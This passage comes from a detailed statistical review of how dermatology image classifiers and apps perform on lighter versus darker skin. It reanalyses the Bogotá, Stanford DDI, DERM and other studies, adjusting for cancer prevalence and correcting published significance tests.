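The same caution applies to AUC-PR. The raw scores cannot be compared directly between the two groups, because the chance level was 0.74 for lighter skin and 0.33 for darker skin. ResNet-50 scored 0.949 on lighter skin and 0.749 on darker skin, which the researchers treat as evidence of worse performance on darker skin. The darker-skin score was further above chance, but that doesn't mean the network did better on darker skin, because the lighter-skin score could be at most 0.26 above chance.

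### The gap at equal prevalence

To remove the effect of prevalence, keep each network's recall and specificity on darker skin and calculate the precision it would have if 74% of the lesions were malignant, as in the lighter group. For ResNet-50, recall is 15/19 and the false positive rate is 16/39:

(0.789 × 0.738) / (0.789 × 0.738 + 0.410 × 0.262) = 0.84

The table compares the published gap with what remains after this adjustment. The last column shows the gap when both groups are instead set to the darker group's prevalence of 33%.

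| Backbone | Darker-skin precision at 74% prevalence | Published gap | Gap at 74% | Gap at 33% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.84 | 0.41 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| MobileNet-V2 | 0.79 | 0.44 | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| EfficientNet-V2-B0 | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| VGG-16 | 0.73 | 0.44 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

The published precision gaps of 0.40 to 0.46 shrink to 0.01 to 0.05 at the higher prevalence and to 0.02 to 0.12 at the lower one, 33%. The higher prevalence limits the gap because even a poor classifier has high precision when most lesions are malignant. ResNet-50's gap of 0.12 at 33% prevalence would matter to patients, but prevalence accounts for at least 70% of the published gap in every network, whichever prevalence is used.

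The accuracy gaps also shrink, from 19–44 percentage points as published to 1–10 points when both groups have 74% prevalence.

All the remaining gaps favour lighter skin, but chance could explain any of them. At equal prevalence, precision depends only on the ratio of recall to the false positive rate. A standard test comparing the logarithm of this ratio between the groups gives z-values, which are differences divided by their expected random error, from 0.34 for DenseNet-121 to 1.63 for VGG-16. All are below 1.96, the conventional threshold for significance.

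However, the sample is too small to rule out a large difference. ResNet-50's ratio was 1.6 times as high on lighter skin (3.1) as on darker skin (1.9). The 95% confidence interval for that factor runs from 0.8 to 3.4, so the network may have worked slightly better on darker skin or much worse.

### Errors in the significance tests

The paper's own z-values are too large. The usual test for two proportions is:

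z = (p₁ − p₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the proportions in the two groups, p is the proportion in both groups combined, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of lesions behind each proportion. For recall, those are the malignant lesions. For specificity, they are the benign lesions, and for precision the flagged ones. The published values can be reproduced only by using all 107 lighter-skin lesions and all 58 darker-skin lesions for every metric, which makes the samples look larger than they were. For ResNet-50, the correction has these effects:

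| Metric | Lesions that count (lighter, darker) | Published z | Corrected z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 78 and 31 flagged | 5.87 | 4.70 |
| Recall | 79 and 19 malignant | 1.67 | 1.11 |
| Specificity | 28 and 39 benign | 1.63 | 1.05 |

The precision gap remains highly significant in all five networks. But this test only compares the two raw precisions, which would differ for almost any classifier when prevalence is 74% in one group and 33% in the other.

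The correction matters more for specificity. MobileNet-V2's published z of 2.38 falls to 1.59, which is no longer significant. VGG-16's falls from 2.58 to 2.09, which is still significant, but the formula is unreliable for counts this small: the network correctly classified 3 of 28 benign lesions in one group and 0 of 39 in the other. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts better, gives a p-value of 0.07. The two specificity gaps reported as significant could therefore both be due to chance.

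The main problem with the recall comparison is that the darker group contained only 19 cancers. ResNet-50 caught 15 of them, or 79%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 57% to 91%. If its recall had matched the 89% it reached on lighter skin, it would have caught about 17, only two more. With 79 cancers in the lighter group and 19 in the darker group, recall on darker skin would have had to be about 55% for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap.

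The study therefore can't show whether recall is equal on lighter and darker skin or lower on darker skin. The researchers take the small recall gaps to mean that recall is less affected than precision. That may be true, but a test with 19 cancers could easily have missed a serious problem.

### Signs of worse performance on darker skin

Some of the evidence supports the researchers' view. Specificity was lower on darker skin in all five networks, and differences in prevalence do not directly explain this. On average, the networks correctly identified 42% of benign lesions on lighter skin and 32% on darker skin.

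AUC-ROC, which depends on neither prevalence nor the threshold, was also lower on darker skin in every network (for example, 0.776 against 0.877 for ResNet-50). In four of the five networks, recall and specificity were both lower on darker skin. A simple shift in scores would have raised one and lowered the other, so this pattern fits networks that are worse at telling malignant from benign lesions on darker skin. The exception, MobileNet-V2, caught a larger share of cancers on darker skin but also raised more false alarms, as it would if it gave darker-skin lesions higher scores.

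All five networks' results were in the same direction, but this is weaker evidence than five separate confirmations because the researchers tested them all on the same 39 benign lesions and 19 cancers. Their training images and shared convolutional design could also make their errors alike.

ResNet-50 flagged 31 lesions on darker skin, of which 16 were benign, and 78 on lighter skin, of which 8 were benign. If doctors had biopsied every flagged lesion, about half of the biopsies on darker skin would have been unnecessary, compared with one in ten on lighter skin. Most of that difference arises because the darker group had more benign lesions and fewer cancers. Even with the specificity it had on lighter skin, ResNet-50 would have raised about 11 false alarms on darker skin, so its lower specificity there accounts for about 5 of the 16.

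It is uncertain how far these numbers apply to an ordinary clinic. The published precision would be a good guide to how often flagged lesions are malignant in a clinic where 74% of lighter-skinned patients' lesions and 33% of darker-skinned patients' lesions were malignant. Few clinics have caseloads like that, especially for screening. Where cancer is rarer, precision would be lower for both groups.

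### Lower performance in Bogotá on lighter skin too

The researchers also tested each network on images from HAM10000. Their figures show that all five networks had lower overall accuracy in Bogotá than on HAM10000, by 6 to 17 percentage points, although they describe the results as close.

Specificity fell most, from an average of 62% on HAM10000 to 42% on lighter skin and 32% on darker skin in Bogotá. The drop of about 20 points between HAM10000 and lighter skin in Bogotá was twice the gap between lighter and darker skin there. DenseNet-121 shows this most clearly, with 65% on HAM10000 and 39% and 38% in the two Bogotá groups. ResNet-50 was the exception, with slightly higher specificity on lighter skin in Bogotá than on HAM10000.

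These results support the researchers' broader argument that good performance on HAM10000 does not guarantee good performance elsewhere. They are weaker evidence that skin tone is the reason, because the patients, clinics and mix of lesions also changed.

The HAM10000 results also show that precision depends heavily on the share of malignant images in the test set. The published precision, recall and specificity of all five networks imply that half of the HAM10000 test images were malignant, compared with only 19.5% of the full collection. The researchers may have balanced the test images as well as the training images. ResNet-50's precision on this test set was 75%. If 19.5% of the test images had been malignant, the same recall and specificity would have given a precision of 42%, lower than the network's 48% on darker skin in Bogotá.

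### Two theses from Universidad El Bosque

Two student theses used versions of the same images. The first, *Características operativas de una prueba diagnóstica* (2024), came out seven months before the five-network paper. Sánchez Zapata and Jaramillo Arboleda wrote it while training as dermatologists, and had helped collect the images. They used 165 images from Colombian patients to test one network trained on HAM10000. They concluded that developers should consider the skin types and the distribution of skin diseases in the population where doctors will use a classifier. The abstract gives no results by skin type, and the university restricts access to the full text.

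Yusunguaira Martínez's (2025) bioengineering thesis, *Desarrollo de un modelo automático para el tamizaje de cáncer de piel*, reports results by skin type. Yusunguaira Martínez trained networks on images from the ISIC Archive to classify lesions as basal cell carcinoma, squamous cell carcinoma, melanoma or benign. The best of the final three candidates was InceptionV3, a convolutional network that applies filters of several sizes in parallel. It correctly classified 90% of held-out ISIC images, but only 73% of 110 BOSQUE images.

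| Fitzpatrick type | Images | Correct class |
|---|---|---|
| II | 10 | 40% |
| III | 59 | 90% |
| IV | 29 | 52% |
| V | 7 | 57% |
| VI | 5 | 80% |

Accuracy was highest on type III skin and lowest on type II, the lightest in the set, even though light skin dominates the training images. Yusunguaira Martínez suggests that the Colombian images differ from the training images in ways other than skin tone. Fair skin in Colombia may have warmer undertones than fair skin in Europe, and lighting and equipment differ too. The BOSQUE photographs were taken with iPhones attached to polarised-light dermatoscopes.

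The result for type II comes from only ten images, and the network misclassified six of them. Three of the six were squamous cell carcinomas that it labelled as basal cell carcinomas. That is an error in a four-class task, but the label would still have warned a doctor deciding whether to order a biopsy. The other three were benign lesions that the network also labelled as basal cell carcinomas, so they were false alarms.

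Yusunguaira Martínez did not group the results as malignant or benign, but the thesis tables contain enough detail to do so. Here, an image counts as flagged as malignant if the network classified it as any of the three cancers.

| | Types II–III | Types IV–VI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers flagged | 51 of 51 | 17 of 20 |
| Benign lesions flagged | 7 of 18 | 13 of 21 |
| Recall | 100% | 85% |
| Specificity | 61% | 38% |
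| Precision | 88% | 57% |
| Precision at 74% prevalence | 88% | 80% |

Prevalence again explains most of the precision gap. It was 74% in the lighter group and 49% in the darker group. If both groups had the higher prevalence, the gap would shrink from 31 points to 8. The remaining gap is larger than that of any of the five networks at the same prevalence, but it is not statistically significant (z = 1.77).

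The recall gap is more notable, with 51 of 51 cancers detected on lighter skin and 17 of 20 on darker skin (Fisher's exact test, p = 0.02). This is better evidence of missed cancers on darker skin than anything in the five-network study, but it depends on three missed cancers, all on type IV skin. The p-value also does not account for other possible comparisons in the same tables. The images come from the same collection, so this is not an independent replication.

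The thesis also gives the diagnoses for each skin type, which the five-network paper does not:

| Diagnosis | Types II–III | Types IV–VI |
|---|---|---|
| Basal cell carcinoma | 42 | 12 |
| Squamous cell carcinoma | 5 | 1 |
| Melanoma | 4 | 7 |
| Benign | 18 | 21 |

Basal cell carcinoma made up 42 of the 51 cancers on lighter skin. Melanoma made up 7 of the 20 cancers on darker skin, compared with 4 of the 51 on lighter skin. The mix of cancer types therefore differed between the two groups, and prevalence adjustment does not correct for that.

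These counts can't simply be applied to the five-network study. The 110 images in the thesis include 20 cancers on darker skin, but the larger set of 165 includes only 19. Either the thesis used some images that were not in the earlier test, or someone changed the diagnosis or skin type of at least one image between the two studies.

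## Gaps found on other image sets and in products

The Bogotá test included too few cancers on darker skin to show whether recall differed. A better-known test at Stanford included more than twice as many, and cancer was about equally common in its lighter-skin and darker-skin groups. Two of the three algorithms tested there missed far more cancers on darker skin than on lighter skin. Some other tests found little or no gap, but they measured overall accuracy or included few cancers on darker skin. Data on products in use also include few cancers on darker skin.

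### The Diverse Dermatology Images set

In *Disparities in Dermatology AI Performance on a Diverse, Curated Clinical Image Set*, Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues (2022) introduced Diverse Dermatology Images (DDI), a public set of 656 clinical photographs. They searched Stanford's records from 2010 to 2020 for biopsied lesions in patients who described themselves as Black, Hispanic or Latino. Because the lesions were biopsied, every diagnosis is based on tissue. The photographs were typically taken with a smartphone from about six inches away. Two dermatologists confirmed each patient's Fitzpatrick type using notes from the clinic visit and photographs.

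For each lesion on type V or VI skin, the researchers looked for one with the same diagnosis on type I or II skin. The two patients had to be of the same sex, within ten years of each other in age, and diagnosed in the same three-year period. If the researchers found no exact match, they accepted a similar diagnosis to keep the ratio of malignant to benign lesions the same. In this study, "lighter" means types I and II, and "darker" means types V and VI.

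| Fitzpatrick types | Images | Malignant | Benign | Prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I–II | 208 | 49 | 159 | 23.6% |
| III–IV | 241 | 74 | 167 | 30.7% |
| V–VI | 207 | 48 | 159 | 23.2% |

The researchers did not match the middle group to the others, so their main comparison leaves it out.

They tested three algorithms:

- ModelDerm is an existing system that they could use only through its website. Its developers trained it mainly on clinical photographs of white and Asian patients.
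- DeepDerm is an InceptionV3 network that Daneshjou and colleagues trained on a mixture of clinical and dermoscopic images, mostly of white patients.
- The HAM10000 network has the same design and training method as DeepDerm, but they trained it only on HAM10000.

On their original test images, the algorithms had AUC-ROCs between 0.88 and 0.94. On DDI, ModelDerm scored 0.65, DeepDerm 0.56 and the HAM10000 network 0.67, where 0.50 is chance. Darker skin cannot account for most of that drop, because the scores on skin types I and II alone were only 0.61 to 0.72. The image type also changed for the HAM10000 network, from dermoscopic images to ordinary photographs.

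### A recall gap at equal prevalence

The table gives results for lighter skin first, then darker skin. The paper does not report precision, but it can be calculated from the other figures to within about one percentage point.

| | AUC-ROC | Recall | Specificity | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelDerm | 0.64 / 0.55 | 41% / 12% | 75% / 89% | 33% / 25% |
| DeepDerm | 0.61 / 0.50 | 69% / 23% | 38% / 68% | 26% / 18% |
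| HAM10000 network | 0.72 / 0.57 | 2% / 6% | 99% / 99% | too few flags |
| Three dermatologists | 0.75 / 0.62 | 84% / 40% | 60% / 79% | 39% / 36% |

DeepDerm caught 34 of 49 cancers on lighter skin and 11 of 48 on darker skin. ModelDerm caught 20 of 49 and 6 of 48. Both recall gaps are statistically significant (p < 0.0001 and p = 0.0025), and differences in cancer prevalence cannot explain them.

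The precision gaps in DDI are only about 8 points, and chance could explain them. Precision was poor for both groups. On darker skin, flagging every lesion would have given a precision of about 23%, roughly the same as ModelDerm's and higher than DeepDerm's. In Bogotá the pattern was reversed, with a significant difference in precision but not in recall.

The HAM10000 network caught one cancer on lighter skin and three on darker skin. The researchers had set each algorithm's threshold on its original test images, and this network's threshold was far too high for DDI, so its recall provides no useful evidence about skin tone. But its AUC-ROC was 0.15 lower on darker skin. Judging by the published confidence intervals, this is the only one of the three algorithms with an AUC-ROC gap clearly larger than chance would produce.

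The threshold also contributed to the recall gaps of the other two algorithms. Both had lower recall but higher specificity on darker skin, which is consistent with giving lesions on darker skin lower malignancy scores. DeepDerm flagged 64% of all lesions on lighter skin and 30% on darker skin. A lower threshold for darker skin would catch more cancers, but DeepDerm's AUC-ROC on darker skin was 0.50, so to match its 69% recall on lighter skin, it would have to flag about 69% of both malignant and benign lesions on darker skin.

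The two groups had similar numbers of cancers but different kinds. Daneshjou and colleagues classed a disease as uncommon if fewer than 1 in 10,000 people develop it or, where no figures existed, if specialists judged it uncommon. Of the 49 cancers on lighter skin, 7 were uncommon, compared with 32 of the 48 on darker skin. These included skin lymphomas, Kaposi sarcoma and cancers that had spread from other organs. The algorithms had seen few such cases in training.

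When the researchers counted only common diseases, ModelDerm's AUC-ROC gap disappeared (0.68 on lighter skin and 0.70 on darker skin). DeepDerm's remained (0.64 and 0.55), as did the HAM10000 network's (0.75 and 0.62). DeepDerm detected 30 of 42 common cancers on lighter skin and 5 of 16 on darker skin. In an earlier version of the study, *Disparities in Dermatology AI* (2021), Daneshjou and colleagues give a p-value of 0.007 for that gap. Rare cancers therefore do not fully explain DeepDerm's lower recall on darker skin, although 16 cancers are too few to measure the remaining gap well. A later reanalysis of DDI, *Disease Burden over Skin Tone* (2026), also found a skin-tone effect, but a small one.

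### Dermatologists looking at the same photographs

Three dermatologists with 5, 9 and 27 years of experience also judged whether each lesion was benign or malignant, and the researchers took the majority vote. The dermatologists saw only the photographs and could not check the patient's history or examine the skin.

The dermatologists caught 84% of cancers on lighter skin and 40% on darker skin. (These figures come from the paper's table. Its text gives 72% and 59%, which don't fit the reported p-value of below 0.0001.) Their precision was almost the same for both groups, at about 39% and 36%. Judged by precision alone, they would seem to have done nearly as well on darker skin, but they missed 29 of 48 cancers there, compared with 8 of 49 on lighter skin.

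Among common diseases, the dermatologists' votes separated malignant from benign lesions about equally well in both groups, with AUC-ROCs of 0.80 and 0.81. But the majority vote identified 39 of 42 common cancers on lighter skin and 10 of 16 on darker skin. The dermatologists seem to have been more reluctant to call a lesion malignant on darker skin, much like an algorithm that gives those lesions lower scores.

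These results make it less likely that the algorithms alone cause the gap. Some of the cancers on darker skin were probably hard for anyone to recognise from a photograph. Photo quality is unlikely to be the reason, because the dermatologists' quality ratings did not differ significantly between the groups.

### Fine-tuning on DDI

Daneshjou and colleagues first tried to reduce DeepDerm's gap without new images. They retrained it with GroupDRO, CORAL and CDANN, three methods meant to make performance more even across groups. GroupDRO, for example, concentrates training on the group with the highest error. The training images had no skin-tone labels, so the researchers defined the groups by each image's source and whether the lesion was malignant. After retraining, AUC-ROC was 0.61 to 0.63 on lighter skin and 0.45 to 0.50 on darker skin, so the gap was no smaller.

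They then fine-tuned DeepDerm and the HAM10000 network on DDI. They could not fine-tune ModelDerm because they had no access to its weights. They trained on 60% of the images, used 20% to choose the best version of each network and tested it on the remaining 20%. They repeated this with 20 random splits and averaged the results.

| AUC-ROC, lighter / darker | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
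|---|---|---|
| DeepDerm | 0.61 / 0.50 | 0.72 / 0.74 |
| HAM10000 network | 0.72 / 0.57 | 0.74 / 0.77 |

The gap closed in both networks. The HAM10000 network's AUC-ROC rose by 0.20 on darker skin and 0.02 on lighter skin after training on about 29 cancers from the darker group in each split. Both networks did better on darker skin than the three dermatologists, whose AUC-ROC was 0.62. The researchers conclude that a lack of diverse training images had limited the original algorithms.

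This is stronger evidence for the role of training data than the Bogotá study, because Daneshjou and colleagues changed the data and measured the result. But the new images introduced darker skin, the uncommon cancers concentrated in the darker group, and Stanford's style of photograph all at once. The photographic style is less likely to explain DeepDerm's improvement, because its original training set already included images from Stanford. Fine-tuning one copy of each network on lighter-skin images and another on darker-skin images, with the same diagnoses in both, would have separated skin tone from the other changes.

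The researchers report only AUC-ROC after fine-tuning, not recall, so a network could still miss more cancers on darker skin at a shared threshold. Each test split contained about ten cancers per group. Averaging over 20 splits makes the results depend less on any one division of the images, but it adds no new patients. The researchers describe dividing the images by skin tone and malignancy but don't mention patients. The 656 images come from 570 people, so photographs of the same person could be in both the training and test sets.

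*DDI-CoCo* (2024) similarly reports that models trained on a 2019 ISIC collection had a skin-tone gap on DDI, and that fine-tuning on DDI reduced it. This confirms the result for other models, but because the study used the same photographs, it does not show whether the result holds for other patients.

### Two studies with little or no gap

Kinyanjui and colleagues found no clear relation between skin tone and accuracy. They sorted test images into eight bands of ITA, the measure of skin lightness, and calculated how often their DenseNet-201 chose the correct diagnosis in each band. They repeated this with ten random divisions of the images and fitted a straight line to the averages.

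On HAM10000, the line of accuracy against ITA was flat, with a 95% confidence interval that allowed for a change of at most one percentage point for every 10 degrees. The researchers also trained a network on 4,467 clinical photographs of 136 skin diseases. Its accuracy rose by about two percentage points for every 10 degrees of ITA toward darker skin, with a confidence interval of one to three points. They describe both results as showing no particular trend, but the second is a small advantage for darker skin.

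Neither result is strong evidence about recall. Because most HAM10000 images show moles, a network could correctly identify nearly all the moles on darker skin and miss most of the melanomas without much effect on its accuracy. Kinyanjui and colleagues did not report the number of cancers in each band or match the bands for prevalence. The darkest bands also had few images, which came from the same collection as the training images. The researchers removed photographs that showed no healthy skin, which excluded some diseases of the palms and soles, where a person's skin tone is hard to judge.

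In a 2026 conference abstract, Parikh describes a ResNet-50 classifier that performed slightly better on darker skin. Parikh used 4,320 images from Fitzpatrick17k, a public collection from online dermatology atlases whose diagnoses mostly lack biopsy confirmation. The test set had 324 images of skin types I to III and 108 of types IV to VI. Overall accuracy was 78%, and recall differed by 0.6 percentage points between the groups. A measure combining differences in error rates was larger, at 0.085, which Parikh attributes to false positives rather than missed cancers.

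The abstract doesn't give the number of cancers in each group. Parikh kept the proportions of malignant lesions and skin types the same in the training and test sets, but cancer prevalence could still differ between lighter and darker skin. If half of the 108 darker-skin images showed cancer and the network detected 80% of them, the 95% confidence interval for recall would be about 68% to 89%. True recall could therefore be moderately higher or lower on darker skin than on lighter skin, even though the measured values were nearly equal.

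A quarter of Parikh's images showed darker skin, compared with fewer than 5% in HAM10000. Parikh found no gap, which fits the idea that more varied training images help. But Parikh trained and tested the network on images from the same collection and did not compare it with one trained mostly on images of lighter skin.

### Four phone apps

In *Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Applications on a Diverse Skin Image Set*, Shah and Agarwal (2026) tested ChatGPT (GPT-4o) and three skin apps (Rash Detector, Rash ID and Skin Scanner) on 102 photographs from DDI. Each of the three skin-type groups had 17 malignant and 17 benign lesions, so prevalence was 50% in each.

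The table combines the answers from the four apps, 68 about cancers and 68 about benign lesions in each group. Precision is calculated from these answers.

| | Types I–II | Types III–IV | Types V–VI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis | 25.0% | 22.1% | 18.4% |
| Recall | 42.7% | 55.9% | 41.2% |
| Specificity | 79.4% | 67.7% | 69.1% |
| Precision | 67% | 63% | 57% |

The first row shows how often an app named the exact disease. This rate falls steadily from lighter to darker skin, but the lightest and darkest groups differ by only 9 answers out of 136, which chance could easily produce. Shah and Agarwal found a significant effect of skin tone on how often the apps agreed with one another, but apps can agree on a wrong answer.

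Recall was almost the same in the lightest and darkest groups and highest in the middle, but the differences were not significant (p = 0.167). Recall was low in every group, and the apps missed more than half of the cancers on both the lightest and the darkest skin. Precision was 10 points lower on the darkest skin than on the lightest, even with equal prevalence, because the apps raised more false alarms there. The test was also too small to confirm a gap of that size.

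All the apps assessed the same 17 cancers in each group, so the 68 answers are not independent. ChatGPT detected 9 of 17 cancers on both the lightest and the darkest skin, a recall with a 95% confidence interval of about 31% to 74%.

The paper's table lists Rash Detector's specificity on types I and II as 0.100, but the totals add up only if it was 1.00. The abstract mistakenly gives the apps' average precision as 67.44%, which is the figure for types I and II alone. The average across all three groups was 62.5%.

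Shah and Agarwal also built a custom version of ChatGPT, gave it the other 554 DDI images with their diagnoses, and instructed it to learn from them. It did no better than ordinary ChatGPT. This does not contradict the fine-tuning result of Daneshjou and colleagues, because they retrained the networks' weights directly, and giving images to a custom chatbot probably does not change its weights.

### DERM in British hospitals

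DERM (Deep Ensemble for Recognition of Malignancy) is a commercial product that some British hospitals use to sort patients with suspected skin cancer. Staff photograph the lesion through a dermatoscope attached to a phone. DERM then suggests a diagnosis and recommends discharge or referral to a dermatologist.

*Real-world post-deployment performance of a novel machine learning-based digital health technology* (Thomas, Hyde and colleagues, 2023) reports DERM's results at two English hospital trusts from July 2021 to October 2022. Among 8,571 lesions with a final diagnosis, recall for skin cancer was 96% to 100%, depending on the hospital and the version of DERM.

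Only 94 of those lesions were on skin recorded as type V or VI, and only one was an invasive skin cancer, a basal cell carcinoma, which DERM correctly referred. A recall of one out of one has a 95% confidence interval from about 21% to 100%, so these data cannot show whether DERM misses more cancers on darker skin. Prevalence was about 1% for types V and VI, compared with 13% for all lesions. Staff did not record skin type for 44% of the lesions, which may have included some cancers on darker skin.

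There were enough benign lesions to estimate specificity, and DERM correctly cleared 39 of 88 (44%) on skin types V and VI. Across all skin types, the older version cleared 41% to 49% of benign lesions and the newer one 70% to 73%. The newer version assessed about two-thirds of the lesions on darker skin, so DERM would have cleared around 65% of the benign ones if it had performed as well there as it did overall. The gap of about 20 points is larger than chance would normally produce, and low prevalence does not explain it. This suggests that DERM raised more false alarms on darker skin, although Thomas and colleagues did not make this comparison or adjust for age or the kind of benign lesion.

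Skin Analytics, the company that makes DERM, has since published results from a much larger group of patients, but without a breakdown by skin type. *Real-world performance of a CE Class III Artificial Intelligence*, by McLauchlan, Jacklin and colleagues, covers December 2023 to November 2025 and includes 90,236 lesions with a known outcome. Recall was between 94.6% and 98.1%, depending on the type of lesion. All the authors work for Skin Analytics.

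Even this larger set may contain few cancers on darker skin. It would include only about 20 if types V and VI were as rare as they were among the recorded skin types in the earlier data, and if cancer was as rare among them. This estimate is very rough because it is based on a single earlier cancer, but it suggests the company would need to combine several years of data, or seek out more patients with darker skin, to measure recall precisely.

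Specificity depends heavily on which lesions a test includes. In the same results, DERM correctly cleared 87.1% of the benign lesions that dermatologists had diagnosed by examination alone, but only 23.7% of those that needed a biopsy. Every lesion in DDI was biopsied, so an algorithm's specificity on DDI is not a reliable estimate of its specificity in ordinary practice.

Skin Analytics' *Instructions For Use Deep Ensemble for Recognition of Malignancy (DERM) v5.0* (2026) state that the company evaluated DERM mostly on skin types I to IV and that doctors should use it "with caution" on types V and VI. They also exclude lesions on the palms and soles and under the nails, so a measurement of DERM's recall in patients with darker skin would leave out acral melanomas, the main kind in those patients.

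Data on darker skin are also limited for DermaSensor, a device that analyses light reflected from a lesion instead of classifying a photograph. The FDA's *DEN230008* (2024) states that less information is available on the device's recall for melanoma in skin types IV to VI. It advises doctors to base referral of suspicious pigmented lesions in these patients primarily on clinical concern.

### Pooled estimates

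Recent reviews have not produced a reliable estimate of the recall gap, although combining studies could in principle make up for the small number of cancers in each. *Automated Skin Lesion and Cancer Detection Using Computer Vision* (Sonune, Ramanathan and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 125 studies but did not pool their results because the images, diseases and testing methods differed too much.

Tjiu and Lu (2025), in *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis*, pooled results by skin tone only for AUC-ROC. Across six studies, the pooled AUC-ROC was 0.89 for skin types I to III and 0.82 for types IV to VI, a significant difference. They also calculated a pooled recall of 91% from a different set of six studies, but did not separate it by skin tone.

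Tjiu and Lu's estimate of a 0.07 gap in AUC-ROC between skin tones has serious problems and should not be used unless someone recalculates it from the original studies. They list the DDI study, by Daneshjou and colleagues, as a test of a ResNet-50 on 1,850 images with an AUC-ROC of 0.90. That study had 656 images, did not report testing a ResNet-50, and found overall AUC-ROCs of 0.56 to 0.67 before fine-tuning. Tjiu and Lu include another of the six studies in the skin-tone comparison of AUC-ROC even though, according to a table in their review, it reported only accuracy. They also allowed skin tone to be inferred from descriptions such as "Asian" or from the country where a study took place.

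## Whether the choice of network changes the gap

Morales-Forero and colleagues blamed the training images for the precision gap in Bogotá because all five of their networks had one. Their results don't support that inference, because the difference in prevalence would have given almost any network a similar gap. In other studies, the choice of network seems to matter. Ten standard backbones trained on the same skin images had accuracy gaps of 19 to 45 percentage points between lighter and darker skin. But the backbones that the researchers retrained with more images of darker skin differed much less from one another.

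### From similar gaps to a cause

The reasoning behind the Bogotá conclusion has three steps:

1. If network design caused the gap, networks with different designs would have different gaps.
2. The five networks had similar gaps.
3. The training images must therefore be the cause.

Step 1 holds only if the designs differ in whatever causes the gap. All five networks were convolutional, so a weakness common to convolutional networks would affect them all. Step 1 also does not allow for design and data causing the gap together, which they can. For example, a shortage of darker-skin images might harm a small network more than a large one.

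The difference in cancer prevalence between skin tones produced most of each precision gap. The recall gaps ranged from 11 points in favour of lighter skin to 5 points in favour of darker skin, but with only 19 cancers on darker skin, that variation could be due to chance.

Step 3 does not account for everything else the networks had in common. In the Stanford test, DeepDerm and the HAM10000 network had the same backbone, InceptionV3, but different training images, and their AUC-ROC gaps were similar (0.11 and 0.15). Inferring from this that the backbone causes the gap would be as weak as step 3, because both training sets showed mostly lighter skin and the researchers tested both networks on the same photographs.

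Networks in such comparisons usually share several things besides their training images:

- **Pretraining:** Most start with weights from ImageNet. If those early filters pick up less detail on dark skin, every network inherits the weakness.
- **Convolution:** Small filters that respond to local edges and colour changes may work less well where a lesion contrasts little with the skin around it.
- **Loss function:** Training usually reduces the average error over all images. If 5% of the images show darker skin, they make up only about 5% of that average, whatever the backbone.
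- **Threshold rule:** A fixed threshold such as 0.5 can be too high or too low for one group in every network.
- **Test set:** All the networks face the same prevalence, diseases, photo quality and labelling errors.

### Agreement on the same test images

A simple formula shows how much less evidence five networks provide when researchers test them all on the same images. Suppose their measured gaps are equally variable and each pair has a correlation of r. The average of the five is then as precise as the average of this many independent results:

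5 / (1 + 4r)

With no correlation, this gives five. With a correlation of 0.5 it gives 1.7, and with 0.8 only 1.2.

Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023), in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, found that systems from competing companies tend to fail on the same examples. On one set of spoken digits, commercial systems from Microsoft, IBM and Google had error rates of 22%, 26% and 47%. If their errors were independent, all three would be wrong on 2.7% of the recordings, but all three were wrong on 12.9%.

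The researchers then applied the method to ModelDerm and DeepDerm on the DDI photographs. For skin types V and VI, both algorithms were wrong on the same photograph 8.2 percentage points more often than they would be if their errors were independent. For types I and II, this happened 1.5 points less often than expected. The researchers call this a new form of racial disparity, because two dermatologists who judged the same photographs showed no significant difference of this kind between skin tones.

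Much of the disparity probably comes from the algorithms' thresholds. Both algorithms flagged few lesions on darker skin, so both missed most of the cancers and correctly classified most of the benign lesions. Multiplying their overall error rates in the Stanford study predicts that both would be wrong on 12% of the darker-skin images. Doing the calculation separately for cancers and benign lesions gives 18%. This difference accounts for about 6 of the 8.2 points, and the remaining 2 points amount to roughly four images.

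Some photographs seem to be hard for both dermatologists and algorithms. Where both dermatologists were wrong, the algorithms failed together more often than they would if their errors were independent, whereas the rate of joint failures matched that prediction almost exactly where both dermatologists were right. Toups and colleagues expect that shared training data and designs also contribute to joint failures, but they could not test this on the commercial systems because the companies disclose too little about them.

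### Six backbones on 114 skin diseases

In *CIRCLe*, Pakzad, Abhishek and Hamarneh (2022) trained six backbones to classify 114 skin conditions in Fitzpatrick17k, the collection of atlas photographs that Parikh also used. The table shows the accuracy of each network. The first two columns of results are unweighted averages of the published accuracies for three skin types each.

| Backbone | Types I–III | Types IV–VI | Gap (lighter minus darker) | Type VI alone |
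|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 36.2% | 44.2% | −8.0 | 33.3% |
| MobileNetV3-Large | 39.8% | 50.5% | −10.7 | 41.3% |
| DenseNet-121 | 41.4% | 52.9% | −11.5 | 50.0% |
| ResNet-18 | 38.0% | 48.1% | −10.1 | 38.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 37.4% | 48.1% | −10.7 | 38.9% |
| VGG-16 | 42.4% | 56.1% | −13.7 | 50.7% |

The gaps are again similar across networks, but here accuracy is higher on darker skin. All six networks did worst on type I or type II. More than two-thirds of the images with a known skin type show types I to III, so accuracy was lower for the group with more training images. The most likely reason is that the groups have different diseases, some easier to recognise than others. These figures measure accuracy across 114 conditions, so they don't show whether any network misses more cancers on darker skin.

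Results for type VI alone varied more between networks. The published rates fit a test set with 126 type VI images, of which MobileNetV2 classified 42 correctly and DenseNet-121 classified 63. The difference is 17 percentage points, compared with 5 over all skin types. Chance alone would not normally produce a difference this large, so the choice of network probably affected performance on the darkest skin.

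The way researchers train a network can matter as much as its architecture. Groh and colleagues earlier trained a VGG-16 on the same collection, and it classified 15.5% of type VI images correctly, the lowest rate for any skin type. Pakzad and colleagues trained the same architecture for longer and with better settings, and accuracy on type VI rose to 50.7%, the third highest of the six types.

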